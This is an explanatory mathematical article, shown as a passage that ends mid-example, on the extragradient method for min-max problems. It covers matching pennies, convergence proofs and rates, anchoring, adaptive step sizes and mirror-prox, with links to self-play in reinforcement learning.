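# Extragradient methods for min-max problems and their link to choosing worst-case opponents

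## What is a min-max problem, and why do plain gradient steps circle?

The extragradient method is an algorithm for min-max problems, where the goal is to find an x that makes a function f(x, y) as small as possible and a y that makes it as large as possible. G. M. Korpelevich published it in 1976 in a Soviet journal of mathematical economics. Min-max problems arise in robust control, in programs that learn a game by playing against themselves, and in the training of generative adversarial networks (pairs of neural networks in which one produces fake data and the other is trained to detect it). The method takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient from the original point. In a game, the trial step moves the opponent to a slightly stronger strategy nearby. Without the trial step, gradient steps can circle the solution instead of approaching it.

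### Matching pennies and its saddle point

A min-max problem is the same as a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's winnings are the other's losses. Player 1 picks x, Player 2 picks y, and Player 1 pays Player 2 f(x, y). The usual small example is matching pennies, in which both players show a coin at the same moment. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (Zhong, Zhou and Peng, 2020) uses a version in which Player 2 wins a penny from Player 1 if the coins match and loses one if they differ.

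A player who always shows the same side will lose to an opponent who notices, so we consider strategies that choose heads with some probability. Let p be the probability that Player 1 shows heads and q the probability that Player 2 does. Player 2's average winnings are then (2p − 1)(2q − 1). If we let x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, each variable runs from −1 (always tails) through 0 (a fair toss) to 1 (always heads), and the winnings are f(x, y) = xy, the standard test function in this field. This is why Garrido-Merchán (2026) describes xy as matching pennies in continuous form in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*.

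A saddle point is a pair (x*, y*) with

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for every x and y.

At a saddle point of a zero-sum game, neither player gains by changing strategy alone, so the saddle point is a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, the saddle point is (0, 0), where each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability.

A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent, searched over the whole strategy set. If Player 1 shows heads three times in four (x = 0.5), Player 2's best response is to show heads always, which wins half a penny a round. The duality gap adds up what the two players could gain by each switching to a best response:

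gap(x, y) = max over y′ of f(x, y′) − min over x′ of f(x′, y).

For matching pennies, the gap is |x| + |y|, which is zero only at the saddle point. If x and y are unbounded, the gap for xy is infinite almost everywhere, so researchers who study that version measure the distance to the saddle point instead.

Most of the theory assumes that f is convex-concave, meaning that its graph curves upward or is straight in x for each fixed y, and curves downward or is straight in y for each fixed x. The function xy is a borderline case because it is linear in each variable.

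### Gradient descent-ascent on xy

The obvious algorithm is gradient descent-ascent. Both players take a gradient step from the current point, x downhill and y uphill, with step size η. If we combine the two gradients into one gradient field, F = (gradient of f in x, minus gradient of f in y), each step moves (x, y) by −ηF. For f(x, y) = xy, the field is (y, −x), so one step replaces x by x − ηy and y by y + ηx.

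Start at (1, 0), where Player 1 always shows heads and Player 2 tosses fairly, and take η = 0.5:

| Step | x | y | Squared distance from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5625 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.375 | 1.953 |
| 4 | −0.4375 | 1.5 | 2.441 |

Player 2 drifts towards heads to exploit Player 1. Player 1 starts losing and drifts towards tails, Player 2 follows, and the cycle repeats. The squared distance from the saddle point is multiplied by 1.25 at every step. In *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) show that for step size η this factor is 1 + η² from any starting point, which takes one line of algebra to check.

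With a smaller step size, the path still spirals outward, but more slowly. At η = 0.5, a full lap takes between 13 and 14 steps and multiplies the distance from the origin by about 4.5. At η = 0.1, a lap takes 63 steps and increases the distance by about 37 per cent. Garrido-Merchán starts at (1, 1) with η = 0.1, and the distance grows from 1.41 to 3.825 after two hundred steps. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the path is a circle. A step of any finite size follows the tangent to the circle and so lands outside it.

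Some values in the table exceed 1, so they cannot be probabilities. Shugart and Altschuler (2025) observe in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* that keeping both players inside the permitted square stops the growth but not the circling.

### Monotone fields

Two properties of F explain the failure and recur in nearly every convergence theorem. Write z for the pair (x, y). The field is monotone if

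(F(z) − F(z′)) · (z − z′) ≥ 0 for every z and z′,

and it is Lipschitz with constant L if the length of F(z) − F(z′) is never more than L times the length of z − z′. Monotonicity holds when f is convex-concave. The Lipschitz constant limits how fast the gradients can change from place to place.

Suppose F is zero at the saddle point z*, as it is for xy. After one step of gradient descent-ascent the new squared distance to z* equals

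old squared distance − 2η F(z) · (z − z*) + η² |F(z)|².

The middle term is progress towards the saddle point and the last term is overshoot. Monotonicity guarantees only that progress is not negative. Strong monotonicity makes F(z) · (z − z*) at least μ times the squared distance to z*, for some μ > 0. Each step then multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − 2ημ + η²L², which is below 1 when η is less than 2μ/L². Yu (2022) states in the lecture notes *Extragradient* that gradient descent-ascent therefore converges at a geometric rate on strongly monotone Lipschitz problems.

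For xy, the field is always at right angles to the line back to the saddle point, so it has no component toward that point and progress is exactly zero. Since L is 1, the overshoot multiplies the squared distance to the saddle point by 1 + η² at each step, which is the factor in the table. Matching pennies is therefore at the edge of the monotone class.

Shugart and Altschuler prove that gradient descent-ascent fails on xy for every step-size schedule that is constant, never negative, or the same for both players. Their argument for non-negative steps is that an update with step sizes α and β multiplies areas in the plane by 1 + αβ, so a patch of starting points can never shrink onto the origin. A schedule that varies over time, differs between the players and is sometimes negative can converge. For example, suppose the players start at (1, 0), with step 0.5 for x and −0.5 for y, and then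 swap the signs. The point moves to (1, −0.5) and then to (0.75, 0), a quarter of the way to the origin. Plain gradient steps therefore fail on xy with the step sizes people normally use, but not with all step sizes.

*Primal Methods for Constrained Variational Inequalities* (Yao, Jolaoso and colleagues, 2026) presents a "universal impossibility theorem" for the last iterate of single-step methods on monotone problems, but the proof covers only one problem, the rotation field (−y, x) on the unit disk, and one family of updates. These updates use one gradient per step, do not correct points that have left the disk, and take step sizes between 0 and 1/2. From any start other than the centre, the sequence either fails to converge or converges to a point at least as far from the centre as its starting point.

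The reason is again the factor 1 + η² in the squared distance. Projecting points that leave the disk back onto it would not help, since they would land on its boundary. Single-gradient steps therefore fail on this monotone problem under every ordinary schedule, which rules out a guarantee for all monotone problems, though they work on many others. The theorem does not apply to the extragradient method, which Yao and colleagues note converges geometrically on the same field.

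### Averaging the path

The older remedy keeps the plain gradient steps but returns the mean of all the points visited (the averaged iterate) instead of the final point (the last iterate). Because the path circles the saddle point, this mean lies near it.

On xy, each step changes x by −ηy, so after T steps the average of y equals (x₀ − x_T)/(ηT), where x₀ and x_T are the first and last values of x. If the path stays bounded, that average shrinks like 1/T. If the path spirals outward without limit, the average diverges too, and Gidel and colleagues show that this happens with simultaneous steps of fixed size on the unbounded problem. When the players move in turn, with y responding to the new x, the path stays bounded but doesn't converge, and its average goes to zero.

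A more general argument for bounded games uses regret. A player's regret is how much more the best single strategy in hindsight would have earned over the whole run. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that, for a class of games that includes matching pennies, the duality gap of the averaged strategies equals the players' total regret divided by the number of rounds, T. This holds because payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, so playing against the opponent's average strategy earns the same as the mean payoff against each of the opponent's past strategies. In a convex-concave game, the gap is at most the total regret divided by T. Standard learning rules keep regret to the order of √T against any opponent, so the gap of the averaged strategies falls like 1/√T.

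The average of the strategies played can be close to equilibrium even when each one is easy to exploit. Garrido-Merchán runs fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past moves, on matching pennies. After twenty thousand rounds, both players have shown heads with frequency 0.5025, close to the equilibrium value of 0.5. But in every round each player chooses heads or tails with certainty, so an opponent who best-responded to that choice would win the full penny.

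### Self-play

Self-play in reinforcement learning is a min-max problem of this kind. Each player is a policy, usually a neural network that turns the state of the game into probabilities over actions. The two networks' parameters are x and y, and f(x, y) is Player 2's expected total reward. Training each policy against the latest version of its opponent is roughly gradient descent-ascent, and Zhong and colleagues found that this training circled the equilibrium in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors.

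In a large game, nobody can calculate f or its gradients exactly, so the training program estimates them by playing the game. A trajectory is the record of one episode's states, actions and rewards, and this field counts samples in trajectories. A policy gradient is an estimate, made from trajectories, of how a player's expected reward changes with its policy parameters. For each action taken, the program finds the parameter change that would make that action more likely and weights it by the reward expected to follow. It then averages the results over the trajectories.

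Averaging is also unreliable with neural networks. The reward is generally not convex-concave in the parameters, so the guarantee no longer applies, and the averaged parameters may not even produce a sensible player. *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) explains that two networks can represent similar functions with very different weights, because reordering the hidden units leaves the function unchanged. A network with the average of their weights may not behave like either one. Averaging may work only if all the networks have similar weights.

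The alternative is to average behaviour. *DREAM* (2020), a regret-based learning algorithm, stores the network from each iteration, or a random subset of them, and draws one at random when it has to play. *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games* (2022), which treats games with very large populations of players, notes that the memory needed grows in proportion to the number of iterations. It instead trains one more network to imitate the past ones, using a buffer of their recorded actions. This works, but it adds a second learning problem with its own errors. A method whose last iterate converges would need neither the stored networks nor the imitation step.

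Circling is also easy to miss. If two policies circle together, a policy's win rate against its current opponent stays flat, which looks like convergence. Garrido-Merchán recommends instead measuring exploitability, which is how much a best response would win against the policy, although this requires computing that response.

It is less clear how far the trouble in small games carries over to large ones. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) compared algorithms over more than 7000 training runs, computing exact exploitability in five large games with hidden information. Researchers had developed several of these algorithms because they believed naive self-play fails in such games. These specialised methods, built on fictitious play, regret minimisation or a growing pool of best responses, did no better than generic policy-gradient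 methods.

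## How does the extragradient method work, and what does it guarantee?

*The Extragradient Method for Finding Saddle Points and Other Problems* (Korpelevich, 1976) begins by noting that the gradient method fails on bilinear functions such as xy. This failure mattered to economists because linear programs and matrix games reduce to finding saddle points of bilinear functions. In a linear program, x represents the plan and y represents the prices of the scarce resources.

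One known way to make gradient steps converge is to replace the function with a modified one that has the same saddle point. Korpelevich kept the original function and changed the method. She doesn't argue against modified functions, but her last example suggests one advantage of keeping the original. In that example, a linear program has separate blocks that share a few constraints, and her method updates each block on its own, given the current prices. Modified functions usually add a penalty on the squared violation of the shared constraints, which couples the blocks. She credits earlier work with the basic idea of using extrapolated prices to steady the gradient process.

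### The two steps

Let z be the current pair of strategies and let P(u) be the point of the allowed set nearest to u. One iteration computes a look-ahead point w and then the new point z⁺:

w = P(z − ηF(z))

z⁺ = P(z − ηF(w)).

Both lines start from z and use the same step size η, differing only in where the gradient is evaluated. Korpelevich proves that the points converge to a saddle point if the allowed sets are closed and convex, f is convex-concave, F is Lipschitz with constant L, at least one saddle point exists, and 0 < η < 1/L.

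In matching pennies, with η = 0.5 and the same starting point, (1, 0), the field is (0, −1), so the look-ahead point is (1, 0.5). The field at that point is (0.5, −1), and applying it from (1, 0) gives (0.75, 0.5). Gradient descent-ascent would have moved to (1, 0.5). With the look-ahead, Player 1 starts moving towards tails one step sooner, in response to the shift Player 2 is about to make.

| Step | Look-ahead point | New point | Squared distance from (0, 0) |
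|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.8125 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.875) | (0.3125, 0.75) | 0.660 |
| 3 | (−0.0625, 0.906) | (−0.141, 0.719) | 0.536 |
| 4 | (−0.5, 0.648) | (−0.465, 0.469) | 0.436 |

The path still turns around the origin, but it now spirals inward. After four steps of gradient descent-ascent, the squared distance from the origin was 2.441. All the points in the table are valid probabilities, so the projections never change them.

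With step size η, one iteration on xy multiplies the squared distance to the solution by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is 0.8125 at η = 0.5. At η = 1 the factor is 1, and the point makes a quarter turn at every step without getting closer. Since L is 1 for this function, Korpelevich's upper limit on the step size cannot be raised in general. Small steps still converge, but slowly. Cutting the distance to a hundredth of its starting value takes 45 steps at η = 0.5 and 926 steps at η = 0.1, and each step requires two gradient evaluations.

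### Why every step gets closer

Korpelevich's proof compares the distances from z and z⁺ to a saddle point z*. It needs one fact about projection onto a convex set: for any point u and any allowed point v,

(u − P(u)) · (v − P(u)) ≤ 0.

In other words, the line from P(u) to u and the line from P(u) to any allowed point v never form an acute angle, so |v − P(u)|² ≤ |v − u|² − |u − P(u)|².

Put u = z − ηF(w) and v = z* into this last inequality. Since P(u) is then z⁺, expanding the squares gives

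|z⁺ − z*|² ≤ |z − z*|² − |z − z⁺|² + 2η F(w) · (z* − z⁺).

We can use monotonicity to remove the unknown z* from the last term. At a saddle point, F(z*) · (w − z*) ≥ 0, so monotonicity gives F(w) · (w − z*) ≥ 0. Replacing z* with w in the last term therefore cannot decrease the right-hand side, so the inequality still holds.

Next, split the move from z to z⁺ into the part from z to w and the part from w to z⁺. After collecting terms, the bound becomes

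|z⁺ − z*|² ≤ |z − z*|² − |z − w|² − |w − z⁺|² + 2(z − ηF(w) − w) · (z⁺ − w).

If the last term had F(z) in place of F(w), it would be zero or negative, because w is the projection of z − ηF(z) and z⁺ is an allowed point. The cost of the replacement is 2η(F(z) − F(w)) · (z⁺ − w), which the Lipschitz condition limits to 2ηL |z − w| |z⁺ − w|. Since 2ab ≤ a² + b² for any two numbers, this is at most η²L²|z − w|² + |z⁺ − w|². The second part cancels against −|w − z⁺|², which leaves Korpelevich's key inequality:

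|z⁺ − z*|² ≤ |z − z*|² − (1 − η²L²) |z − w|².

Each step therefore reduces the squared distance to every saddle point by at least (1 − η²L²) times the squared length of the trial step. In the first step of the example, the trial step has length 0.5, so the guaranteed reduction is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The actual reduction is the same, because on xy the inequality holds with equality at every step.

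The decreases in squared distance imply that the method converges. Their sum cannot exceed the starting squared distance, so the trial steps shrink to zero. The points stay bounded, so some subsequence converges. The trial step from its limit has length zero, which happens only at a saddle point. Because the distance to this saddle point never rises, the whole sequence converges to it.

The proof doesn't require F to come from a function f, so Korpelevich states a second theorem for variational inequalities, where the goal is to find an allowed z* with F(z*) · (z − z*) ≥ 0 for every allowed z. This covers some games with more than two players. The theorem requires a monotone field, and the fields of many games aren't monotone, so it doesn't support her statement that the method "generally converges for an arbitrary game".

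### Bilinear problems and plain minimisation

For a bilinear problem with a unique saddle point and non-negative variables, Korpelevich proves convergence at a geometric rate. After finitely many steps, every variable that is zero at the solution becomes exactly zero and stays there. The method then updates the remaining variables as it would in an unconstrained bilinear problem whose matrix is invertible and smaller than the original.

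On that smaller problem, the trial step is at least η/‖B⁻¹‖ times as long as the distance to the solution. Inserting this into the key inequality shows that each step multiplies the squared distance by at most

q = 1 − (η²/‖B⁻¹‖²)(1 − η²‖A‖²).

The best step size is 1/(√2‖A‖), which gives q = 1 − 1/(4‖B⁻¹‖²‖A‖²). For xy, both norms are 1, so the best step size is about 0.71 and q is 3/4. The guarantee weakens when some terms of the payoff have much smaller coefficients than others. If f = x₁y₁ + 0.1x₂y₂, then ‖B⁻¹‖ is 10 and q rises to 0.9975. As a shortcut, Korpelevich suggests solving the remaining linear equations directly once the program has identified which variables are zero.

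For minimising a single convex function, she finds no advantage over the gradient method. The gradient method converges under the same assumptions for any step size below 2/L, twice her limit, and it uses one gradient per step. The difference lies in a property that Gorbunov, Loizou and Gidel (2021), in *Extragradient Method*, examine in detail. A field is cocoercive if, for some constant ℓ,

|F(z) − F(z′)|² ≤ ℓ (F(z) − F(z′)) · (z − z′) for every z and z′.

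The gradient of a smooth convex function satisfies this condition with ℓ = L. In a plain gradient step without constraints, the progress term 2ηF(z) · (z − z*) is therefore at least 2η|F(z)|²/L, which exceeds the overshoot η²|F(z)|² whenever η is below 2/L. For xy, the right-hand side of the definition is always zero, so no ℓ satisfies the condition. The extra gradient is useful only when the field rotates strongly enough to violate it.

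### The proximal point method

The proximal point method is older and harder to run, and it explains why the look-ahead works. It takes a step using the gradient at the point where the step arrives:

z⁺ = z − ηF(z⁺).

Since z⁺ appears on both sides, a program must solve an equation at every step. Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, write the same step as a smaller game: find the saddle point of

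f(x′, y′) + |x′ − x|²/(2η) − |y′ − y|²/(2η).

The added terms penalise each player for moving far from the current strategy. They also make the smaller game strongly convex in x′ and strongly concave in y′, so it has exactly one solution.

On xy with η = 0.5, the proximal step moves from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.4), which reduces the squared distance to the solution (0, 0) from 1 to 0.8. In general, the step multiplies the squared distance by 1/(1 + η²), which expands to 1 − η² + η⁴ − η⁶ + ⋯ when η < 1. The extragradient factor is the first three terms of this series, 1 − η² + η⁴. The gradient descent-ascent factor is 1 + η², so its second term has the wrong sign and the distance grows.

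A direct way to solve the proximal equation is to guess z⁺, compute z − ηF(guess), and use the result as the next guess. Cevher, Piliouras and colleagues (2023), in *Min-Max Optimization Made Simple*, show that this works when η is below 1/L, and that at η = 1/(2L) each repetition at least halves the error. For xy with this η, starting from (1, 0) gives (1, 0.5), (0.75, 0.5), (0.75, 0.375) and so on, approaching (0.8, 0.4). The first of these points is the gradient descent-ascent step and the second is the extragradient step.

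Extragradient thus stops the calculation after two repetitions. Arkadi Nemirovski proved in 2004 that two are enough for the averaged-iterate guarantee below on bounded sets. Cevher and colleagues instead use a number of repetitions that grows with log T, where T is the number of steps. Their proof is simpler because their method follows almost the same path as the proximal method, but the extra gradients worsen the rates by a factor of log T.

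Extragradient approximates the proximal point method, but it can diverge when the step size is large, whereas the proximal point method converges for any positive step size. On the objective xy with a step size of 10, each proximal point iteration divides the squared distance to the solution by 101, while each extragradient iteration multiplies it by 9901.

Gorbunov and colleagues found a subtler difference between extragradient and the proximal method. The proximal method is gradient descent on a field whose value at z is F(z⁺), where z⁺ is the method's next point, and this field is cocoercive whenever F is monotone. The corresponding field for extragradient, F(z − ηF(z)), is cocoercive when F is linear, but for every step size up to 1/L there is some monotone Lipschitz F for which it is not. In such a case, one extragradient step can push two points further apart even though it brings both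 closer to the solution, so proofs for the proximal method don't automatically apply to extragradient.

### How fast the average and the last iterate converge

Korpelevich's general theorem guarantees convergence but does not bound its rate. Later work proved rates for different outputs and measures of error. The bounds below hold up to constants for all monotone Lipschitz fields after T steps with exact gradients.

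| Output | Error measure | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the look-ahead points | Duality gap | 1/T |
| Last iterate | Duality gap | 1/√T |
| Last iterate | Length of F | 1/√T |
| Last iterate of an anchored version | Length of F | 1/T |

On unbounded sets the duality gap can be infinite, so researchers restrict the best responses to a bounded region around the solution. The length of F is easier to compute, and without constraints it is zero exactly at the saddle points. Many papers report its square, and a 1/T rate for the square is the same result as a 1/√T rate for the length.

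**The averaged iterate.** Nemirovski obtained the 1/T rate in 2004 for bounded sets, using mirror-prox, a version of extragradient that allows other measures of distance. For the Euclidean case, we can obtain it from Korpelevich's proof by comparing z⁺ with an arbitrary allowed point u instead of z*. For η up to 1/L, the same steps give

2η F(w) · (w − u) ≤ |z − u|² − |z⁺ − u|².

Added over T steps, the right-hand side telescopes to at most the squared distance from the starting point to u. Convexity and concavity turn the average of the left-hand terms into a bound on the duality gap of the averaged look-ahead points:

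gap ≤ D²/(2ηT),

where D is the distance from the starting point to the furthest allowed point. For matching pennies from (1, 0) with η = 0.5, D² is 5 and the gap is at most 5/T. The regret argument for plain gradient steps gave only 1/√T.

In *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods*, Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019) proved a 1/T rate without assuming bounded sets. They did this by first showing that the points the method generates stay in a bounded region. No method that uses only gradients can guarantee that the duality gap shrinks faster than order 1/T on all such problems.

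**The last iterate.** Averaging is awkward for neural networks, so the last iterate matters more in self-play. Without constraints, the trial step has length η|F(z)|. Adding up Korpelevich's inequality then shows that, among the first T + 1 points, at least one satisfies

|F(z)|² ≤ |z₀ − z*|² / (η²(1 − η²L²)(T + 1)).

This guarantee covers the best iterate. It would also cover the last iterate if the length of F never increased from one step to the next. Golowich and colleagues (2020), in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate*, gave the first 1/√T rate for the last iterate, but assumed that the derivatives of F are Lipschitz. Gorbunov and colleagues removed that assumption, and found their proof by turning the search for the worst possible field into an optimisation problem that a computer could solve.

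Without constraints, two inequalities are enough to prove that |F(z⁺)| ≤ |F(z)| when η is at most 1/L. The points z and z⁺ differ by ηF(w), so monotonicity gives F(w) · (F(z) − F(z⁺)) ≥ 0. The points w and z⁺ differ by η(F(w) − F(z)), so the Lipschitz condition gives |F(w) − F(z⁺)| ≤ |F(w) − F(z)|. Squaring both sides of the second inequality, expanding, and applying the first gives the result.

Constraints complicate this argument because F need not be zero at the solution. If a player minimises x over the interval from 0 to 1, the solution is x = 0, but the gradient there is still 1. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, handled this with the tangent residual, which counts only the part of the gradient step that the constraints allow. They proved that the tangent residual never rises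 under extragradient, whereas the duality gap can rise between steps even in simple bilinear games. Their original proof relied on an identity between degree-8 polynomials in 27 variables, which they found by computer and later simplified. No general last-iterate rate was known before this result, even for two-player matrix games.

Golowich and colleagues also proved that extragradient's last iterate cannot do better than 1/√T over all problems. This is consistent with geometric convergence on bilinear games because the geometric factor depends on the game. Suppose f = σxy and the step stays at 0.5, as it would have to if another part of the game had a Lipschitz constant of 1. The final length of F is small when σ is large, because the distance to the solution shrinks quickly, and also when σ is tiny, because F is small from the start. It is largest when σ is about 2/√T. From a starting distance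 of 1, the final length is about 0.12 for T = 100, where the worst σ is 0.2, and about 0.06 for T = 400, where the worst σ is 0.1. Taking four times as many steps halves the final length, as the 1/√T rate predicts.

Upadhyaya, Latafat and Giselsson (2025) proved a slightly better result for a fixed game in *A Lyapunov analysis of Korpelevich's extragradient method with fast and flexible extensions*. As T grows, the error eventually falls below any fixed multiple of 1/√T. Their proof uses a quantity that never increases, applies to constrained problems, and equals |F(z)|² when there are no constraints. Because its sum over all steps is also finite, it must shrink faster than 1/T. A program can compute this quantity without knowing the solution, so the researchers also use it to decide how far to follow faster, Newton-like directions without losing the convergence guarantee.

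### Anchoring

A small change removes the 1/√T limit for the last iterate. Yoon and Ryu (2021), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, add a pull back towards the starting point z₀ to both lines of the method:

w = z + (z₀ − z)/(k + 2) − ηF(z)

z⁺ = z + (z₀ − z)/(k + 2) − ηF(w),

where k counts the steps from 0. The pull, known as anchoring, weakens as k grows. With a step size that starts at 0.618/L and declines to about 0.437/L, they prove

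|F(z_k)|² ≤ 27L²|z₀ − z*|² / ((k + 1)(k + 2)).

Yoon and Ryu's proof tracks the sum of |F(z_k)|², with a weight that grows like k², and F(z_k) · (z_k − z₀), with a weight that grows like k. This sum never increases. Because F is monotone, the second weighted term is at least about −k|F(z_k)||z₀ − z*|, so |F(z_k)| must shrink at least as fast as 1/k. They also prove that no deterministic gradient-based method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

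Sohrabi, You and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method*, explain the gain by regrouping terms. If β is the weight of the pull towards z₀, an anchored gradient step is an ordinary step on the field F(z) + (β/η)(z − z₀), which is strongly monotone even when F is not. Extragradient converges geometrically on such fields. *A Unifying View of Anchoring via Operator-Side Tikhonov Regularization* (2026) shows that, for step sizes η up to 1/(4L), each step multiplies the distance to the solution by at most 1 − ημ/2, where μ is the strong-monotonicity constant. A constant pull would move the solution towards z₀, so the pull has to fade.

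Anchoring goes back to a 1967 method by Benjamin Halpern for finding fixed points. *Anchored Extra-Proximal Methods* (2026) describes how Halpern's method speeds up the proximal point method, and how Yoon and Ryu kept the speed-up while using only evaluations of F. For fixed-point problems with a preset number of steps, infinitely many algorithms reach the same optimal rate. *Direct Acceleration of Stochastic Root-Finding Without Variance Reduction and Regularization* (2026) builds on one that uses a different form of anchoring, which also works for min-max problems.

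In the worst case, plain extragradient with its best constant step size needs about 40,000 steps to guarantee that |F| is at most 0.01L times the starting distance, while Yoon and Ryu's bound guarantees this for the anchored method after about 520. But on xy itself plain extragradient is much faster. After 100 steps with η = 0.5, it is about 0.00003 from the saddle point, while the anchored method is still about 0.02 away because its pull towards the start shrinks only like 1/k. Anchoring therefore protects against games with very weak payoffs in some directions, but it slows the method down on well-conditioned ones.

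Sohrabi and colleagues reach the same 1/k order with one gradient per step by reusing an earlier gradient. Their constant is 264, compared with Yoon and Ryu's 27, so they need about three times as many steps to guarantee the same accuracy. Their guarantee therefore requires more gradients in total, although actual performance may differ.

### When the Lipschitz constant is unknown

All of these step sizes depend on L, which users rarely know. A cautious overestimate makes the steps needlessly small, and some problems have no finite L over the whole allowed set. Korpelevich's proof uses L only to bound F(z) − F(w), so a program can instead measure the ratio |F(z) − F(w)|/|z − w| at the two points it has just visited and shorten the step if η times this ratio is too close to 1. Researchers proposed such rules from the 1980s onwards, but they proved only that the points eventually converge.

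Shen and Kılınç-Karzan (2026), in *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities*, prove a rate for the last iterate without needing to know L. The tangent residual eventually falls below any fixed multiple of 1/√T, which matches the result for known L. An earlier adaptive method had a similar guarantee for the duality gap, but its steps could only shrink, so a bad start could leave them too small for the rest of the run. The steps in Shen and Kılınç-Karzan's main versions can grow again.

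The new methods also cover fields that are Lipschitz on every bounded region but not overall. For these fields, the program tries a step and shortens it if it fails a check, which happens only finitely many times in a run. In tests on matrix games, sparse regression, group fairness and a sampling-design problem, the new methods compared well with existing ones. The gains were largest on the fairness and sampling problems, which have no global Lipschitz constant. *Parameter-Free Adaptive Extragradient Methods for Generalized-Smooth Variational Inequalities* (2026) continues this work for fields that satisfy a smoothness condition weaker than Lipschitz continuity.

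## What do the mirror-descent variants change?

Every method described so far uses Euclidean distance, which suits probabilities poorly. Raising the probability of heads from 0.50 to 0.51 and raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 are equally long moves, but the second halves the chance of tails. Mirror descent, which Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin published in 1983, is gradient descent with a distance that the user picks to fit the allowed set. On its own it circles in matching pennies, as gradient descent-ascent does, but adding a look-ahead step turns it into mirror-prox, which converges.

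### Bregman divergence and the prox step

The user starts by picking a strongly convex function h on the allowed set. The Bregman divergence from z to another point u is the height of h at u above the tangent to h at z:

D(u, z) = h(u) − h(z) − ∇h(z) · (u − z).

Strong convexity with constant K means that the divergence D(u, z) is at least (K/2)|u − z|², so if it goes to zero, z converges to u. The divergence isn't a distance, because D(u, z) and D(z, u) can differ and the triangle inequality can fail.

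A prox step from z along a gradient vector g moves to the allowed point z′ that minimises

η g · z′ + D(z′, z).

The first term falls as z′ moves downhill, and the second rises as z′ moves away from z. Two choices of h cover most uses.

If h(z) = ½|z|², then D(u, z) = ½|u − z|². Completing the square shows that the prox step gives the allowed point nearest to z − ηg, which is the projected gradient step in Korpelevich's method.

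For a vector of probabilities, the usual h is the negative entropy, the sum of z_j ln z_j over all actions j. The divergence is then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of u_j ln(u_j/z_j), which also serves as the penalty in KL-regularised training of language models. The move from 0.50 to 0.51 has a KL divergence of 0.0002, and the move from 0.98 to 0.99 has one of 0.0031, about sixteen times as much. Minimising with the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1 gives

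new z_j = z_j exp(−ηg_j) / (sum over k of z_k exp(−ηg_k)).

This is the multiplicative weights algorithm. It multiplies each action's probability by a factor that is smaller for actions with larger losses, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. It needs no projection, but it never reduces a positive probability to exactly zero, whereas Korpelevich's method can do so in finitely many steps. An action whose probability starts at zero stays at zero, so every action must start with a positive probability.

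### Mirror-prox

Mirror-prox takes two prox steps from the same base point z:

w = the prox step from z along F(z)

z⁺ = the prox step from z along F(w).

With the squared distance, this is the extragradient method. Nemirovski's *Prox-Method with Rate of Convergence O(1/T) for Variational Inequalities* (2004) derives it from the proximal point method, as the two-repetition shortcut described earlier. With step size η = K/(√2 L), the average of the look-ahead points after T steps satisfies

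gap ≤ √2 L Θ / (K T),

where Θ is the largest divergence from the starting point to any allowed point. The choice of h affects all three constants L, Θ and K, so it can make the guarantee much better or worse.

With entropy, we measure a change of strategy by adding up the absolute changes in the probabilities. In a matrix game where no payoff exceeds M in absolute value, a change of size δ shifts the expected payoff of any opposing action by at most Mδ, so L is M. K is 1, and if the players have m and n actions and start from uniform strategies, Θ is ln m + ln n. With 10,000 actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, the gap is therefore at most about 26/T.

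With the squared distance, Θ is about 1 for the same game, but L is the largest singular value of the payoff matrix. For random payoffs of ±1, L is about 200, so the bound is about 280/T. For some payoff matrices of this size, L is 10,000, which raises the bound to about 14,000/T. Entropy therefore gives a much better guarantee in large games, although either method can converge faster than its bound guarantees.

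Nemirovski tested the entropy version on random sparse games with up to 20,000 actions per player. In the largest one, 2,048 steps took about an hour and cut the duality gap from 0.0018 to 0.0000053. The program adjusted the step size as it ran. In this game the average step size grew to more than 400, while the theoretically safe value was about 0.125. He warned that the good results might reflect special features of randomly generated games.

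The two players can also use different distances. Nemirovski used the squared distance for one player and an entropy of matrix eigenvalues for the other to compute the Lovász capacity of a graph, which is an upper bound on how much information a noisy channel can carry without error.

### One step on matching pennies

Suppose Player 1, the minimiser, shows heads with probability p = 0.8, and Player 2, the maximiser, shows heads with probability q = 0.5. Both use entropy and a step size of 0.25. Player 1's expected loss is 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. Player 2's expected gain is 2p − 1 from heads and 1 − 2p from tails.

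For a player who shows heads with probability r, the KL divergence from the equilibrium strategy, a fair toss, is

½ ln(0.5/r) + ½ ln(0.5/(1 − r)) = −½ ln(4r(1 − r)).

Player 1 starts at −½ ln 0.64 = 0.223 and Player 2 at 0.

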